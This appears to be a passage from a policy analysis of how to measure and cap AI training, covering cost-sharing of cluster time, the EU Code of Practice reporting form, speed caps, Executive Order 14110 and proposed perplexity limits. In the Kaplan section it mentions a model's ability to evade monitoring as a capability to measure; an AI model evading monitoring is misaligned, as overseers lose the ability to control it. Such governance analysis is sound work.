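Sharing chips also makes FLOP harder to count. Erben and colleagues note that when several processes run on one chip, current tools can't measure each one's utilisation separately. For example, a chip might be used to train one model in 16-bit numbers while running another in 8-bit numbers to answer questions. They suggest using the peak speed for the smallest number format in such cases, which may overstate the total. They think such cases are rare in the training of leading models.

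### Possible repairs

The obvious way to remove large clusters' advantage is to multiply the makespan by the cluster size. If the run is the only job on its cluster, this gives accelerator-hours.

The Llama-sized run takes 25.1 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, 26.4 million on 16,384 and 30.2 million on 100,000. The largest figure is only 20% above the smallest, whereas the longest duration was 41 times the shortest. Unlike duration, chip-hours are highest on the largest cluster, because its chips spend more time waiting.

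On a shared cluster, the same repair also counts idle chips toward each job's total. Ten days on 100,000 chips is 24 million chip-hours. With only A and B on the cluster, the time-proportional rule assigns 15 million to A, which occupied 12 million, and 9 million to B, which occupied 7.2 million. The other 4.8 million are the idle chip-hours after B finished, which the rule divides between the two jobs. An operator may want customers to pay for idle chips, but idle chips don't make a model more capable. Leaving out the idle time would assign each job only the chip-hours it occupied.

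Multiplying accelerator-hours by the chip's speed and utilisation would remove the remaining differences between clusters, but that is the formula for estimating training FLOP from hardware.

The weighted-area rule, which charges a job for its time and its locks, leads to the same result more directly. If each chip counts as a storage key with a weight of 1, the charge is almost exactly the accelerator-hours and doesn't depend on other jobs. If the weight is the chip's peak speed, the charge is the most FLOP the chips could have done in that time. In the example, this is 9.0 × 10²⁵ on the smallest cluster, 9.5 × 10²⁵ on the middle one and 1.1 × 10²⁶ on the largest. The same model would then be above a threshold of 10²⁶ on the largest cluster and below it on the other two, so the meter would again have to account for utilisation.

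On a blockchain, the purpose of the rule is to make weights rise with demand. Such weights would make things worse for a regulator, because a model trained in a month when chips were scarce would count for more than an identical one trained later.

A more useful repair is to report duration alongside total FLOP, and the EU already has a form for this. It is part of the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For the AI Office, a provider fills in:

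- the training time in days, with a description of the period it covers
- the "hardware days" for each type of chip
- the training compute, to at least two significant figures
- the energy used for training, if the provider can estimate it.

National authorities get only a range for the duration, such as one to three months, and the order of magnitude of the FLOP. Companies that build products on the model get neither figure. The AI Office and the national authorities must each request the information meant for them and state the legal basis for the request.

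Dividing the hardware days by the days gives the average number of chips. The form requires only one significant figure for each, but that is enough to tell the example clusters apart, because the rounded entries would give about 2,000, 14,000 and 100,000 chips.

The entries can also be used to check the FLOP figure. For example, the form's sample values, which aren't meant to describe a single model, are 400,000 A100 days, 200,000 H100 days and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At their peak speeds for 16-bit numbers, those chips could do 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the utilisation would have to be 86%. Even if both hardware figures had been rounded down as far as possible, it would be 72%, still well above the usual range of 20% to 60%. If a provider entered these values, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether the hardware days were incomplete or the training had used 8-bit numbers.

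The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. However, Annex XI of the AI Act requires technical documentation to include both training time and computational resources, so providers outside the Code have to record them too.

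### Where shared time is the scarce thing

A makespan share can be attractive for billing for the same reason it is unsuitable for a threshold. Most of a research cluster's cost is the same whether its chips are busy or idle. Suppose the cluster in the example costs €1 million a day. At a fixed price that covers the costs when every chip is in use, A would pay €5 million and B would pay €3 million, so the operator would lose €2 million on the half of the cluster that sits idle after B finishes.

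Under the time-proportional rule, A pays €6.25 million and B €3.75 million, which covers the full €10 million. When C joins, A pays €5 million, B €3 million and C €2 million of the same total. A and B save money when someone uses the idle half, so they have a reason to choose start times that leave room for others or to look for a partner. Here, A's charge should depend on C.

In *Fair Cost-Sharing Methods for Scheduling Jobs on Parallel Machines*, Bleischwitz and Monien consider agents who each own one job and together have to pay for the makespan. They look for cross-monotonic methods of dividing the cost, in which no agent's share goes up when more agents join. Such methods also prevent groups of agents from gaining by misstating what the service is worth to them, but the charges may recover the cost only approximately.

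These researchers thus aim to make the charge for an unchanged job fall, which would wreck a compute threshold. The time-proportional rule doesn't always lower the charge. If a second four-day job joined A, B and C, the best possible makespan would rise to 14 days and A's charge would go back up from 5 to 5.83.

In *Cost Sharing Methods for Makespan and Completion Time Scheduling*, Brenner and Schäfer give a method for sharing the makespan that is the best possible by one measure of economic efficiency. They also prove that no budget-balanced method exists if the cost depends on when each job finishes instead of when the last one does. Given these results, makespan seems to be an unusually convenient cost to share.

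Makespan can be a poor guide to scheduling if several organisations own the machine. *Efficiency and Equity in the Multi Organization Scheduling Problem* (Durand and Pascual, 2021) studies organisations that pool their computers and jobs to minimise the overall makespan, on the condition that no organisation finishes later than it would have on its own machines.

For example, two universities might each own half of a cluster. The first has three four-day jobs, which would take 12 days on its own half. The second has one six-day job. If they pool the halves, they can finish everything in ten days by running two of the short jobs on one half, and the long job and the remaining short job on the other. The order of those last two jobs doesn't affect the makespan, but if the short one goes first, the second university waits until day ten for a result it could have had on day six. Durand and Pascual's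 condition requires the long job to go first, so the first university still saves two days and the second loses nothing.

Users of NERSC, NCAR and CSC can work out the charge from their own job, and none of the three centers bills by makespan. NCAR perhaps comes closest to charging users for delaying others, with a discount for those willing to wait and a surcharge for those who aren't.

Research on cloud pricing comes closer. Acilan and colleagues mention CloudPack, which uses Shapley values to divide costs among jobs sharing machines and accounts for how flexible each job is. They also mention pricing that changes with how much jobs slow each other down. They note that cloud models usually treat a job's needs as plain quantities, such as an amount of memory, and don't track which jobs block each other.

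The nearest equivalent in AI clusters divides energy instead of time. A program that serves a language model answers many requests in one batch. Each step of the batch uses some energy on work that all the requests share, mostly reading the model's weights from memory. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) presents StepSplit, which divides the energy among the requests by Shapley value. It relies on measurements showing that a step's energy is the shared part plus whatever each request adds.

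With that structure, the Shapley value of a single step can be computed without averaging over orders. Each request is assigned an equal part of the shared energy plus the energy it added. If reading the weights took 8 joules and each of four requests added 1 joule, each would be assigned 2 + 1 = 3 joules. The Shapley charges for A and B follow the same pattern. A and B split the six days when both were running, and A is charged for the other four.

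Adding C broke that pattern because the schedule would have been different without A. StepSplit has the same problem when removing a request changes which steps the program runs, and solves it by replaying the scheduler on an ordinary processor. Without such a shortcut, computing the Shapley value requires a separate run on the AI chips for every subset of the requests. StepSplit comes far closer to measured Shapley values than splitting in proportion to tokens does, and it can run while the model is serving users.

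Other systems use approximations. *FaasMeter* (2024) measures the energy used by small programs on shared servers and treats exact Shapley values as infeasible. It divides idle power equally among the programs, and the energy used by the software that manages them according to how often each one runs.

Similar methods exist for carbon emissions. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) describes one that uses the Shapley value to attribute a data centre's emissions, including those from manufacturing the hardware, to its workloads. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) uses a simpler rule for small shared services, dividing their emissions in proportion to each user group's net payments for them. It regards actual resource use as a better basis than costs, but uses costs because there are no detailed data on which resources the users of those services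 consume.

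## Rules and proposals that limit speed, time or capability

Adding chips shortens a training run, so a threshold on duration favours whoever has the largest cluster. Some proposals for international agreements on AI limit the speed of the cluster instead. Together with a limit on training compute, a speed cap sets the least time in which anyone can reach that limit:

minimum duration = training FLOP / permitted FLOP/s.

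A computation of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s makes it ten times as long, about 3.2 years.

Both figures assume the chips run at peak speed throughout. A cap on clusters would normally refer to peak speed, because an inspector can calculate it from the number and type of chips. Real runs are slower, and at 40% utilisation the minimums rise to 289 days and 7.9 years.

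### Speed limits in three proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in each proposal they compare. The highest speed limit in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would instead limit the number of chips, banning clusters larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities.

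The last two columns show how long a cluster at the speed limit would take to reach the FLOP limit:

| Proposal | FLOP limit | Speed limit | At full speed | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |
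| Aguirre, reporting | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days | 289 days |
| Scher and colleagues, prohibition | 10²⁴ | 16 H100s | 2 years | 5 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10²² | 16 H100s | 7 days | 18 days |

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ operations per second applies only to running a model, so the 116 days in that row would be a minimum training time only if the cap also covered training. The two caps are meant to keep AI from becoming too powerful and from operating too quickly. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 0.8 trillion operations per token, so it could still produce about 120 million tokens a second under the speed cap.

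The lower speed limit affects training more directly. In Aguirre's example of how a government could implement the plan, any cluster with fast connections and a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. If each permission covers only a small amount of computation, the governor can stop a run by withholding the next one. Chips could also hold a list of the other chips they may connect to, so that the hardware would limit the size of a cluster.

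Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers, so the second figure presumably counts operations on numbers with far fewer bits. A speed cap would have to specify the number format, or developers and inspectors could differ severalfold on how large a cluster is legal.

Scher and colleagues propose the chip limit so that inspectors can watch every sizeable cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, but only a week or two to reach 10²², the level above which training needs approval. They also want to restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same FLOP.

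### Time to notice a run

A longer minimum duration gives a regulator more time to find and stop a forbidden run before the model is finished. This table shows how long a run takes on clusters of different sizes at 40% utilisation. The largest cluster matches Epoch AI's capacity figure for the biggest known AI data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

| H100s | Peak FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
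|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁹ | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 3 days | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,500,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 5 hours | 2 days | 20 days |

On 100,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP can finish before the AI Act's two-week notification period ends. A cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would lengthen the run to about a month, so the Commission would receive the notice in time to ask questions while the model was still training.

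The length of an undeclared run matters only if somebody can find the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually spot a facility with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, if its owner isn't hiding it. But the two researchers can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A run on 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only a month to reach 10²⁵, and inspectors would have that long to find it.

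They also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. If that compute fell tenfold, the warning time would fall tenfold too, unless the speed cap were also lowered.

A speed cap restricts total training compute to some extent even without a separate limit on the total, because training runs rarely last longer than six months. In that time, a cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s can do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, slightly more than Grok 4's estimated total. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, it can do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than twice the total for Llama 3.1 405B. But developers might accept longer runs if the same cap slowed all their competitors.

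The cap mainly costs the developer time, since a smaller cluster can still train the same model.

### The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 had a speed threshold as well as its better-known FLOP threshold. Companies had to tell the US government about large computing clusters they acquired, developed or possessed, including where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to clusters that met all of these conditions:

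- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

This was only a reporting requirement, so it didn't slow anyone down. A cluster at the threshold could perform the order's 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

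Here too, whether a cluster exceeds the threshold can depend on the number format. xAI's 100,000 H100s in Memphis had a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, but their peak on 8-bit numbers was about twice the threshold.

A speed threshold without the networking condition would also catch buildings full of machines that can't work together on one model. Aguirre calls limits on connections between chips "crucial", because training large models currently requires very fast connections. In training Falcon-180B, each chip had to receive about 5.5 billion numbers per step to combine the gradients. At two bytes per number, this takes 0.9 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection and 88 seconds over a one-gigabit connection.

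Training across many smaller sites weakens any rule based on the size of a single cluster. The US export rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips is broader than the executive order in this respect because it can treat separate data centres as linked if their network lets them work as a unified whole.

### Cost and benchmark scores

A threshold on training cost would need frequent adjustment. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about five times as much compute after four years, so a regulator would have to lower a dollar threshold to about a fifth of its original level to keep covering models trained with the same amount of compute.

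Cost also depends on how quickly the developer wants the result. In the earlier example, the Llama-sized run took 14% more chip-hours on 100,000 chips than on 16,384. NCAR applies a billing factor of 1.5 to urgent jobs and 0.7 to jobs that can wait, so the same job costs more than twice as much when it is urgent. A cost threshold would therefore treat a run as larger if the developer wanted it finished sooner, even if the resulting model were the same.

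Benchmark scores measure something closer to what regulators care about, but they can't trigger duties before training. A developer who wants to stay below a threshold also has little reason to get the best possible score out of its model, so regulators would need their own testers.

### Perplexity as a common limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. It is a function of the loss:

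loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

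Pachocki suggests shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also hopes that developers will agree on such limits.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP, which is that it also reflects better data and algorithms. If a developer learns to train an equally good base model with a tenth of the compute, the FLOP total falls tenfold but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers it to compute for this reason. (METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do.)

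The measure is harder to compare between companies, because each developer uses its own test data and models split text into tokens differently. For example, a model that divides a text into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.9 has a total loss of 90. A second model that predicts the whole text equally well, but divides it into 90 tokens, has an average loss of 1.0. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. Measuring the loss per byte of text would then remove most of the difference caused by tokenizers.

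A company could also worsen its model's perplexity to make the model look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to tokens that occur. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler versions could be hard to tell from legitimate design choices.

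### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures for several OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

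| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with almost the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

A FLOP total works only slightly better here. It includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably increased total compute by less than 10%.

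The second drawback is that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training setup or the test format. The third is that a limit only on pre-training will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

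Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. His measures would cover more of what matters than loss does, but most of them require a trained model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among reasoning models with public parameters and the same base perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller because a cap would push companies to work harder on everything after pre-training.

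### How fast the loss is falling

A perplexity limit also needs a forecast of when developers will reach it, and OpenAI's data make this difficult. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A limit 0.05 below the current loss would take more than two years to reach at the old rate and under four months at the new one.

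Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. In the law by Besiroglu and colleagues used earlier, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.18, if the developer divides compute well between parameters and data. With compute growing fivefold a year, that part shrinks by about 25% a year, so each year's reduction is about a quarter smaller than the last.

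The same law shows roughly how large the departure is. The loss falls at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the logarithm of compute. A developer whose compute had been growing fivefold a year would have to increase it about 90,000-fold a year to make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast, which is impossible. If its pre-training compute had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, an increase of about 18-fold a year would be enough.

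In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. The loss data fit this account fairly well, since Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up, and the new rate may not last.

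Part of it could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but says OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

Capability indexes don't show the same break in trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Perplexity tests one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model reason over many. If the hypothesis is correct, a sudden fall in loss needn't mean an equally sudden rise in what finished models can do.

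### Limiting the share of compute for research

Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they consider other ways of slowing AI development better. They worry most about what they call overhang. While a limit holds, companies keep discovering better algorithms that they aren't yet allowed to use fully. If the limit ends, or one company breaks it, progress could catch up very quickly. Even so, they say the delay may be worthwhile, and regulators could lift the limit gradually.

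One alternative limits the share of its compute that a company uses to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and capabilities research, and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's example, reallocation cuts capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. The paper roughly estimates that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

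This is in effect a speed cap that rises with the company's total number of chips. A company with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s could use 225,000 of them for capabilities research, or about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak, roughly twice the threshold in Executive Order 14110. It could divide those chips among many experiments or put them all into one run. At 40% utilisation, a single run on all 225,000 would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 130 days. If the company doubled its total number of chips, the same run could take half as long and still comply.
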